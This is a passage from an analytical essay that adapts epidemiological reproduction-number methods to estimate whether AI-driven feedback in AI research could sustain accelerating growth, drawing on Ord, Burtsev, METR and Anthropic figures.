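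*Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases* (Roberts and Nishiura, 2011) shows how much the treatment of imports can matter. The H1N1 influenza pandemic reached New Zealand in April 2009 with students returning from Mexico. A preliminary study co-authored by Nishiura put R between 1.8 and 2.2. To reproduce that estimate, Roberts and Nishiura fitted a growth rate of 0.258 per day to local cases from 2 to 13 June. They then applied the gamma formula with Dutch generation intervals, which had a mean of 2.70 days, and got an R of 1.93 (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.15).

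They then fitted a renewal equation in which imported cases could infect people. Their preferred version allows a day for travel and assumes that the epidemic abroad was also growing, so most infected travellers had caught the disease recently. It gives an R of 1.25, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.47 that does not overlap the first one. The share of transmission that must be prevented to bring R down to 1 falls from 48% to 20%. Five other versions give values from 1.18 to 1.37. *Transmissibility of 2009 pandemic influenza A(H1N1) in New Zealand*, which also allows for imported cases, puts the peak R before late June at 1.55.

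The first estimate was high partly because of imports and partly because, as Roberts and Nishiura also found, the age structure of infections had not settled. Most infectors in the first two weeks had caught the disease only recently, so transmission was happening after shorter intervals than the formula assumed. Dividing 1.25 by 1.93 gives 0.65, but that ratio combines both effects, so it does not measure s.

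### Chips, people and AI

In AI research, the equivalent of imported cases is outside growth, meaning progress from inputs that the feedback loop does not produce. The main ones are computing power and human researchers. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold per year from 2023 to 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold per year, doubling every seven months. The computing power that developers use to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010, although data after 2024 are scarce.

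Their calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, the two growth rates add. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 1.10 per year, and four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute is a rate of 1.39 to 1.61, so compute would account for 56% to 59% of the total. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes an even split between compute and software.

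The software half is not s, because people did most of that work. Software may also account for less than the whole half. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as the West Virginia method estimates imports. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that compute and software grew together, so gains that researchers credit to software may have come from compute or been possible only because of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there are enough chips to exploit them. In that case, if companies stopped adding chips, capability would eventually stall, however good the algorithms became.

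AI's own contribution is harder to measure. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that the scale used for the estimate came from Epoch AI, that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and that Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

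### What a share of 26% would imply

Suppose, only for illustration, that 26% is the share s. The 13-fold annual rise in questions per dollar then gives these reproduction numbers:

| Mean generation interval | Inferred R, equal intervals | R with s = 0.26, equal intervals | R with s = 0.26, exponential intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
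| 1 year | 13 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| 2 years | 169 | 44 | 1.6 |

Without the correction, R is above 1 for every interval. With it, the loop can sustain growth without outside help only if the mean interval is long enough. R exceeds 1 when the mean is longer than about 6.3 months if all intervals are equal, or about 13 months if they are exponentially distributed.

The choice of scale now matters in the same way. If every interval is one year, an analyst who measured progress by the square root of questions per dollar and used the same s would get 0.94 instead of 3.4.

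### Why 26% is not a measured s

Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of work that Claude led, whereas s is the share of gains that AI caused. The tasks that Claude led may have contributed far more or far less than 26% of the improvement in the next model, and people might have done some of them anyway. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI agents write code and run experiments, while people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If we counted all the work on which AI collaborated, s would be over 0.9 and R for six-month intervals would be at least 3.2. If we counted only the work Claude did fully autonomously, both would be zero.

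Other company data have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, experiments and changed lines of code, which mostly measure activity.

The dates do not match either. Roodman and Bye's cost series covers about five years, but Claude's share was only 1% in March 2026, according to KSL. With an s of 0.01 and one-year intervals, R would be 0.13, so nearly all the growth in those years would have come from outside the loop. The formula also assumes that s is constant, but the share rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The series follows the cheapest model from any company, whereas the 26% covers only Anthropic.

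A deeper problem is that the inputs to research multiply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose AI quadruples a company's research labour while the company quadruples its computing power for research. Progress becomes four times as fast. More labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast, and more computing power alone 1.9 times. Labour accounts for 38% of the increase if we add it first and 71% if we add it last.

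Labour and computing power overlap as inputs, because AI systems that do research run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI does more of the research because a company has given it more chips, some of that extra work arguably counts as growth from outside the loop.

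METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring AI's causal effect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute can still drive much of the underlying progress, just as a steady rise in infected travellers drives an epidemic without raising its growth rate.

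If AI contributed nothing before the speed-up and the pace has since doubled, half of current progress is new, and METR's figure of 80% of the acceleration amounts to 40% of current progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute in step with its AI labour, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Its share of current progress would then be below 25%. If growth is 13-fold a year and every generation interval is six months, R is 1.4 on METR's figure and below 0.9 on Tadepalli's.

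The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Lorica gives METR's range as 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and 1.4 if they include other companies' models. If we keep the 80%, AI's share of current progress would be 7% for a speed-up of 1.1, 23% for 1.4 and 52% for 2.9.

Productivity surveys can't settle the matter, because faster labour does not speed up progress by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. In a METR note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, two of its authors call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

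Anthropic may have to make this judgement for its own safety rules. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold in those rules requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

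### When AI pays for its own chips

One could object that chips and staff are not outside the loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and researchers, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in one of their models and consider it self-evident that it already operates within individual companies.

It is unclear how much of the spending belongs inside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Some of that investment could count as the offspring of existing models, because investors respond to progress. But investors are also paying for models that do not exist yet, and money that arrives before a model cannot be that model's offspring.

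If we do count the spending, we also have to count the time it takes. We apply the share correction to each route separately, multiplying the route's share of growth by its average-interval factor, 1/M(−r). Suppose that research by AI accounts for 26% of growth, with an interval of six months, and that AI's earnings account for half of the remaining 74%. Suppose also that the earnings from a better model take exactly a year to pay for chips and staff that improve its successor.

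| Route | Share of growth | Interval | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by AI | 26% | 6 months | 0.94 |
| Spending that AI pays for | 37% | 1 year | 4.8 |
| Outside growth | 37% | none | none |

The total is now about 5.7. If the spending took two years to have its effect, the total would be about 63. A slower route must produce more offspring to explain the same growth, so counting the spending as part of the loop makes R depend even more heavily on an interval that nobody has measured.

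Spending can legitimately be counted inside or outside the loop, depending on the question. Similarly, every case imported into New Zealand in 2009 was a local case somewhere else, so a calculation for the whole world would have had no imports. But it would not have told New Zealand's health department whether the disease could sustain itself there if the border closed. Spending is part of the loop when the question is whether the AI industry can finance its own growth, but not when the question is whether AI research would keep accelerating without more chips or people. For the second question, R in this example is 0.94. A company could test that directly by freezing its chips and staff for a year and seeing how much progress continued, but it would risk falling behind its competitors.

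## Generation times that change while growth is measured

The calculations for AI research so far have used one generation interval for the whole period of growth. But AI systems that write code and run experiments may shorten the development cycle as well as improve its results. Virus variants posed a similar problem, because faster growth could mean that each infected person infected more people or infected them sooner.

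Suppose a development cycle at an AI company takes six months and multiplies capability by 1.5. If capability is the quantity that reproduces, R is 1.5 and the growth rate, r, is ln 1.5 divided by half a year, or 0.81 per year. The company then shortens the cycle to three months, with the same gain per cycle. The growth rate doubles to 1.62 per year, but R is still 1.5. An analyst who measures the new growth rate but still uses the six-month interval would estimate R as exp(1.62 × 0.5), or 2.25.

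| | Cycle length | True R | Growth rate | R inferred with a six-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 months | 1.5 | 0.81 per year | 1.5 |
| After, if cycles became shorter | 3 months | 1.5 | 1.62 per year | 2.25 |
| After, if each cycle achieved more | 6 months | 2.25 | 1.62 per year | 2.25 |

The last two rows have the same growth rate, so the analyst cannot tell them apart without knowing the cycle length.

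A growth rate measured across the change is also hard to interpret. If each cycle multiplies capability by 1.5, a year with one six-month cycle and two three-month cycles multiplies it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The formula then gives an R of 1.84 with a six-month interval and 1.36 with a three-month interval. The average cycle length, four months, gives the correct R of 1.5, but anyone who knows that there were three cycles can get this directly from the cube root of 3.4, without using the growth rate.

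### Ord's model

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lets the length of a cycle vary. He writes Aₙ for capability after n cycles and Tₙ for the length of the nth cycle. Capability rises in a single step at the end of each cycle.

Ord uses this model to ask when growth leads to a singularity, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. He doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. A singularity in a model shows that something the model leaves out must become important before that date.

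Economists' models of AI research often produce singularities because they treat feedback as continuous. If capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per six months, it reaches infinity after six months. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of each six-month cycle, each cycle adds A² to capability.

| Cycle | Capability at the end | Gain over the cycle | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
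| 1 | 2 | 2-fold | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 42 | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43-fold | 1.1 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807-fold | 0.6 months |

Capability grows very fast, but there is no singularity, because capability is finite after every cycle and only two cycles fit into a year.

The last column shows why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. Doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the gain it produces, so a one-second cycle that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. Every cycle in the table takes six months, which rules out a singularity, but the doubling time still falls towards zero, so someone who looked only at doubling times might expect one.

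Ord's theorem states that capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum;
- Aₙ grows without bound.

Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after any finite number of cycles. It can pass every level before a given date only if infinitely many cycles finish before then, which requires their lengths to have a finite sum. Aₙ must also grow without bound. If both conditions hold, Aₙ passes any chosen level after finitely many cycles, and therefore before the date given by the sum.

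Cycle lengths that shrink towards zero do not always meet the first condition. If the nth cycle lasts 6/n months, the first 12,367 cycles take about five years, but the total time grows without limit. There is therefore no singularity, even if capability is multiplied by 2ᴬ in each cycle, which is far faster than anything in the table. If the nth cycle instead lasts 6/n^1.01 months, the infinite series of cycles takes about 50 years in total. Capability reaches infinity in that time even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to it.

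The second example also shows that the theorem can be far from practice. For capability to rise by just 20 units, AI would have to complete about 272 million cycles, and the cycle length would by then have fallen from six months to about a twentieth of a second.

Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends little on the size of R. In the example with tiny additions, a singularity occurs even though the ratio of each Aₙ to the previous one falls towards 1. With six-month cycles, no singularity occurs, however large the ratio becomes.

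The choice of scale also matters less here than it does for R. If capability grows without bound, so does its logarithm, and each cycle takes the same time on either scale. The exceptions are measures that can reach infinity while others stay finite, such as the average time between a machine's failures.

### Cycles that shorten by 10% each time

Ord mentions cycles that become 10% shorter each time as one pattern that would produce faster-than-exponential growth. If the first cycle lasts T₁, the total is

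T₁(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T₁/(1 − 0.9) = 10T₁

With a first cycle of six months, infinitely many cycles fit into five years. If each one multiplies capability by 1.5, there is a singularity at the end of the fifth year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. A loop needs some minimum time to produce an improvement. The table compares the first case with one where cycles shorten in the same way until they last a month, then stay at that length.

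| Cycles completed | Capability | Time taken, no minimum | Time taken, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 | 7.6 | 24.6 months | 24.6 months |
| 10 | 58 | 39.1 months | 39.1 months |
| 18 | 1,478 | 51.0 months | 51.0 months |
| 30 | 192,000 | 57.5 months | 63.0 months |
| 40 | 11 million | 59.1 months | 73.0 months |

With a minimum cycle length of one month, growth becomes exponential after 51 months. Capability then doubles every 1.7 months, compared with about every 10 months at the start. R is 1.5 throughout, but an analyst who still assumed six-month cycles would infer an R of 1.5⁶, or 11.4, from the later growth.

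Burtsev finds a similar limit on the growth rate in his model. However fast research becomes, a small extra gain in capability cannot amplify itself at a rate above ln R divided by the delay around the loop. This limit is R = exp(rT) solved for r, where T is the delay.

Ord thinks a floor of this kind is particularly likely, and describes the phases that would follow if each cycle multiplied capability by a constant factor. Progress starts as an exponential driven by people. It then accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, and settles into a faster exponential once the cycles cannot get any shorter. Finally, capability levels off as it nears some limit, such as the best that the available hardware or training data allow. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth in the third phase would be linear.

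### What measurements can and cannot settle

The two cases in the table are identical for the first 51 months, so no measurement of capability or cycle length in that period could distinguish them. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth in one period can make up for slow growth in another.

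Analysts often measure an elasticity instead, the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. In the standard economic model, where progress is proportional to a fixed power of capability, an elasticity above 1 guarantees a singularity, meaning that capability reaches infinity in finite time. This is not true in all models. If capability A grows at the rate A ln A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which exceeds 1 whenever A does, but there is no singularity. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can reduce the generation time.

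Noise makes the problem worse near the borderline between a finite and an infinite total time. The total is infinite if the nth cycle lasts 6/n months but finite if it lasts 6/n^1.01 months. At the hundredth cycle, these two lengths differ by less than 5%, and nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to tell them apart.

These limits are part of the case for Ord's proposal that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times. In the first example, two successive reports giving generation times of six months and then three would be enough to correct the mistaken R of 2.25. Regular reports would also show whether cycles were still getting shorter, though not how short they could get. But because the possible loops take anywhere from seconds to decades, a company could report its pretraining cycle accurately while a faster loop produced most of its growth.

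Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite Ord's paper and reach a similar conclusion about fixed delays. In one of their models, improvements take a fixed time to deploy before they add to research labour. They prove that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity. During a period as long as the delay, all the labour comes from systems that existed before the period began, so it can add only a finite amount.

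Growth in this model can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and Li, Gao and colleagues' illustrative values for the returns to research, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Capability that rose from 10 to 100 in one such period would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after. The proof also requires every improvement to be delayed. They note that it does not cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel, which would be the counterpart of a reactor's prompt neutrons.

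Ord thinks AI's self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026. But Ord warns in his paper that the absence of a singularity shouldn't be very reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### Too few generations

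Even if the cycle length stayed fixed, the Euler–Lotka equation would apply only once growth had settled into a steady rate, which takes several generations. AI research has probably not had that many. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is less than one generation if generations last six months. With generations of that length, an improvement Claude helped make in August 2026 would not speed up further research until February 2027.

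A small simulation shows what this does to an estimate of R. Suppose that people produce 100 improvements per quarter, and that this number never changes. From quarter 0 onwards, each improvement also leads to others through AI. A quarter of its offspring arrive after three months, half after six and a quarter after nine, so the mean interval is six months. If R is 0.8, the first few quarters are:

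- quarter 0: 100
- quarter 1: 100 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 100) = 120
- quarter 2: 100 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 120 + 0.5 × 100) = 164
- quarter 3: 100 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 164 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.25 × 100) = 201

An analyst measures growth over each year and puts it into the Euler–Lotka equation with the correct generation intervals. The table also includes a loop with an R of 1.2.

| Year | Improvements in the last quarter, R = 0.8 | Inferred R | Improvements in the last quarter, R = 1.2 | Inferred R |
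|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 1.50 | 339 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 327 | 1.19 | 715 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 388 | 1.09 | 1,257 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 454 | 1.03 | 3,174 | 1.24 |

The first loop cannot sustain growth, and its output will level off at 500 improvements per quarter. Yet after a year (two average generations), the analyst infers an R of 1.5. Output is rising only because AI has started to contribute. Unlike the imported cases in the previous section, the outside input to this loop does not grow.

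Growth slows down in both loops, so a slowdown in the second or third year would not show that R was below 1. In the first loop, where the true R is 0.8, the estimate falls towards 1 and never reaches 0.8, because the equation gives an R of 1 for any output that has levelled off. In the second loop, where the true R is 1.2, the estimate takes about ten generations to come within 0.04 of the true value. With six-month generations, that is five years, during which R and the intervals would have to stay constant.

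The renewal equation avoids both problems. People made 100 of the 120 improvements in quarter 1, and dividing the remaining 20 by 0.25 × 100 gives the correct R of 0.8 straight away. For a real company, however, the analyst would have to know the intervals and how many improvements people would have made without AI.

An observer might want to know whether progress is accelerating before estimating R. Li, Gao and colleagues calculate how many improvements the observer would have to see to tell, using a model where cycles get shorter on average but vary randomly in length. In one version, each improvement doubles the efficiency of AI software. The first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes about 24% less time on average than the one before, which leads to a singularity after an average of 19 months. An observer has to see nine improvements to distinguish this from steady growth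 with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Those nine improvements take 17.3 months on average, which leaves an average of 1.7 months before the singularity.

Smaller improvements make the test much quicker. If each one raises efficiency by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, but they arrive within 6.6 months on average, which leaves about ten months. Acceleration would therefore be harder to detect in time if progress came in a few large jumps, as it might if most gains required a new training run.

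These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they are optimistic because they assume an observer who knows the initial pace, how strong any acceleration would be, and the date of every improvement. If the initial pace were unknown, Li, Gao and colleagues expect that the test would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. Outsiders usually see only the models that AI companies choose to release.

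## A reproduction number built from a model of AI research

Epidemiologists can also calculate R without a growth rate, by multiplying the number of people a case infects per day by the length of the infectious period. Burtsev similarly calculates a reproduction number for AI research, R_AI, without inferring it from a benchmark trend. R_AI depends on how strongly AI speeds up research and how quickly research gets harder.

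### The parts of the model

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale of cost, so a gain of 0.01 means that research tasks cost about 1% less. The model then needs five quantities:

- The pace, v, is the capability gained per year.
- The recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in the pace that one extra unit of capability could bring.
- The surviving share, χ, is the part of that potential that gets through testing, training and deployment. If AI writes code faster than anyone can check it, χ falls.
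- The hardening, σ, is the proportional fall in the pace for each extra unit of capability, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. (Earlier sections used σ for a standard deviation.)
- The delay, τ, is the time before a gain in capability speeds up research.

Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.8 and σ is 2, and a company gets an extra gain of 0.01. Better AI could raise its pace by 3%, but the pipeline reduces this to 2.4%. Harder problems lower the pace by 2%. R_AI is the ratio of these two effects, 2.4/2 = 1.2.

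To see how the delay comes in, let ξ(t) be the company's lead over the path it would have followed without the extra gain. Hardening slows the company at once, while the feedback arrives τ years late. The lead therefore changes at the rate

v × [χa ξ(t − τ) − σ ξ(t)]

If the lead grows exponentially at rate λ, then ξ(t − τ) = ξ(t) exp(−λτ). Dividing by ξ(t) and rearranging gives

λ + vσ = vχa exp(−λτ)

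When λ is zero, the lead neither grows nor shrinks, and the equation reduces to χa = σ. Burtsev therefore defines

R_AI = χa/σ

A small lead grows if R_AI is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The pace v cancels out of R_AI, so in this model, adding chips or staff speeds everything up, including the hardening, but does not change whether R_AI is above or below 1.

### The Euler–Lotka equation again

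Dividing the equation for λ by vσ gives

R_AI = (1 + λ/(vσ)) exp(λτ)

This is the Euler–Lotka equation with λ in place of r. The factor exp(λτ) comes from a fixed delay of τ, and the factor 1 + λ/(vσ) is the SIR formula for an exponentially distributed wait with mean 1/(vσ). The generation interval is the delay plus the wait, so its mean is τ + 1/(vσ).

The wait arises because a lead keeps producing gains until harder problems erode it. A company that is slightly ahead works on slightly harder problems, so without feedback it would lose a fraction vσ of its lead each year. While the lead lasts, it produces further gains at the rate vχa, as an infected person produces new cases until recovery. Multiplying that rate by the lead's mean duration, 1/(vσ), gives χa/σ again.

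Burtsev's reference scenarios use a delay of half a year. They start with σ at 2 and the pace without feedback, v, at 1/24 per year, so vσ is 0.083 per year. The mean wait is 12 years and the mean generation interval is 12.5 years, even though each improvement begins to help after six months.

If R_AI is 1.2, λ is about 0.016 per year, and a small lead takes 44 years to double. Someone who mistook the half-year delay for the whole generation interval would calculate R_AI as exp(0.016 × 0.5), or about 1.008, which makes the excess over 1 about 25 times too small. Ignoring the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile causes the same kind of error.

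The interval shortens as the pace increases because the company reaches harder problems sooner. Throughout the table, R_AI stays at 1.2 and the delay stays at half a year.

| Pace | Mean generation interval | λ (per year) | Doubling time of a small lead | R from the delay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12.5 years | 0.016 | 44 years | 1.01 |
| 10 times faster | 1.7 years | 0.11 | 6.2 years | 1.06 |
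| 100 times faster | 0.62 years | 0.30 | 2.3 years | 1.16 |
| No limit | 0.5 years | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 1.20 |

A real company has more than one delay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, while better hardware must wait years for factories and construction. Suppose that, at 100 times the reference pace, software contributes 0.8 to R_AI with no delay and hardware contributes 0.4 after four years. The total is still 1.2, but λ drops from 0.30 to 0.15. Software's contribution is below 1, so growth also depends on hardware, and the hardware delay slows it, as delayed neutrons slow growth in a reactor.

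### Why a benchmark's slope is the wrong input

On Burtsev's scale, the slope of a capability trend is the pace, v, but the equation uses λ, the growth rate of a small extra gain. If costs fall 13-fold a year, v is about 2.56 per year, but λ could be positive, negative or zero. The earlier calculation combined the same 2.56 with a six-month interval to get an R of 3.6, but it treated capability itself as the thing that reproduces, so it doesn't estimate R_AI.

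To measure λ directly, an experimenter would have to give one of two identical AI companies a small advantage and track how the advantage changed. If it grew, R_AI would be above 1. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole AI company.

A change in the slope is more informative, but only if outside inputs stay constant. In that case, the pace rises at about the rate λ, which is 1.6% a year with Burtsev's reference values and an R_AI of 1.2. A loop with an R_AI of 0.8 would speed up just as much if its chips and staff raised research productivity by 3.3% a year. Actual inputs to AI research have been growing far faster than that.

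Progress has also sped up sharply for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, long before Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research.

R_AI is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the R of earlier sections. Squaring the number of questions per dollar doubles every distance on the logarithmic scale, which halves both a and σ and leaves their ratio unchanged. But replacing the logarithm with the number itself changes R_AI. A constant percentage lead is then a growing absolute lead, so σ effectively falls by 1. In the example with χa = 2.4 and σ = 2, R_AI becomes 2.4/(2 − 1) = 2.4.

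### Four scenarios

Burtsev uses the model to compare four strengths of feedback. Capability starts at 0 and approaches a limit of 1, the most that current research methods could achieve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when capability reaches 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) when it reaches 0.8. The surviving share χ rises from a half towards 1, while hardening increases as capability nears the limit. The table gives the dates in years after 2026, and R_AI at the start and at its peak, calculated from Burtsev's formulas.

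| Recursive gain, a | R_AI at start | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback can speed up progress a great deal even if R_AI stays below 1. With a = 0.5, R_AI never exceeds 0.18, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a = 3, R_AI is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. R_AI has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AGI arrives, but the company keeps the progress it made. With a = 15, superintelligence arrives less than half a year after AGI.

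The dates follow from the assumptions, and Burtsev doesn't offer them as forecasts. The 24 years in the first row come from surveys in which experts put AGI around 2050. Nobody has directly estimated the recursive gain, the shape of the hardening or how quickly χ rises. The dates also depend on where the thresholds are set. If the superintelligence threshold were 0.7 instead of 0.8, reaching it without feedback would take 56 years instead of 96.

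The assumed limit also determines the generation interval. In this model, the starting value of vσ is 2 divided by the number of years it would take to reach the limit at today's pace. Burtsev sets that number at 24. If costs fall threefold a year, they would fall about 280 billion-fold in 24 years. If current methods could reduce costs by only another 1,000-fold, the limit would be 6.3 years away at today's pace, and the mean interval would be 3.6 years instead of 12.5.

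### Laboratories that help one another

Advances also spread between companies, and Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix like the next-generation matrix for several types of infector.

Suppose two companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own feedback, and each also passes on 0.4 to the other. If both start with a small extra gain of 1, the next generation of gains at each company is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so the gains grow at both companies, although neither could sustain them alone. Someone assessing only one company could therefore find an R_AI below 1 while the industry's was above it.

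Burtsev compares three ways of organising the industry, again with invented parameters.

| Organisation | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The competing blocs reach AGI first because they put in the most effort. The open laboratories put in the least, and each has a reproduction number below 1 on its own, but they go from AGI to superintelligence fastest because they share so much. Total spending would be a poor guide to which industry was closest to the threshold.

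### The same threshold as an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues reach a closely related condition from economics. They ask how much faster algorithmic efficiency, A, improves when A is 1% higher, with human labour and computing power held constant. If the absolute rate of improvement rises by more than 1%, the proportional growth rate rises too, and the acceleration sustains itself.

If Burtsev's capability is the logarithm of A, the two conditions are the same. A 1% increase in A raises the absolute rate by 1% if the proportional pace stays constant. Hardening subtracts σ% and feedback adds χa%, so the elasticity of the absolute rate with respect to A is 1 − σ + χa. It exceeds 1 exactly when χa is greater than σ. With the earlier values χa = 2.4 and σ = 2, the elasticity is 1.4 and R_AI is 1.2.

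Locating the threshold does not require a generation time, because λ is zero there and exp(−λτ) equals 1 for any delay τ. But an elasticity of 1.4 does not by itself determine how fast the acceleration would be. Ord calls generation time a neglected parameter in this sort of model.

To use the condition, Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

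(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that both triple every year, the return is 1. The last factor is the gain on Epoch AI's index from each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which is about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

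For the actual rise, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had improved by 16 index points over the preceding period, so the gain was about 9% per point, which gives a product of 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, the product would be 0.28.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The next table keeps the 9% and the tripling of research effort but varies the efficiency estimate across the range that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

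| Annual growth in efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 |

The highest estimate puts the loop above the threshold. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled during the last four, the recent rise would be about 17% per point, enough to cross the threshold with a return of 1. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as very loose.

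Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a single measure of AI progress hides a bottleneck. AI has to learn to do more of the tasks in AI research and also do more work per chip. Efficiency gains alone leave AI waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. Each kind of progress has its own return to research effort, and both returns must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration.

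Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. These results are consistent with the product of 0.56, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop so far, while Tadepalli calculates whether it would eventually sustain itself if past trends in automation continued. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and limits on it could stop the acceleration even if both returns were high enough.

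### Measuring the feedback directly

An AI company could estimate the recursive gain by randomly assigning research teams a newer or an older model and comparing their progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes related trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Such a trial shows how much AI helps now, but researchers would have to repeat it with models of different capability to find how the help grows with capability. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons over time are difficult because human participants differ in skill.

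Teams also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could cancel the benefit of a better model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and computing power that teams receive. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

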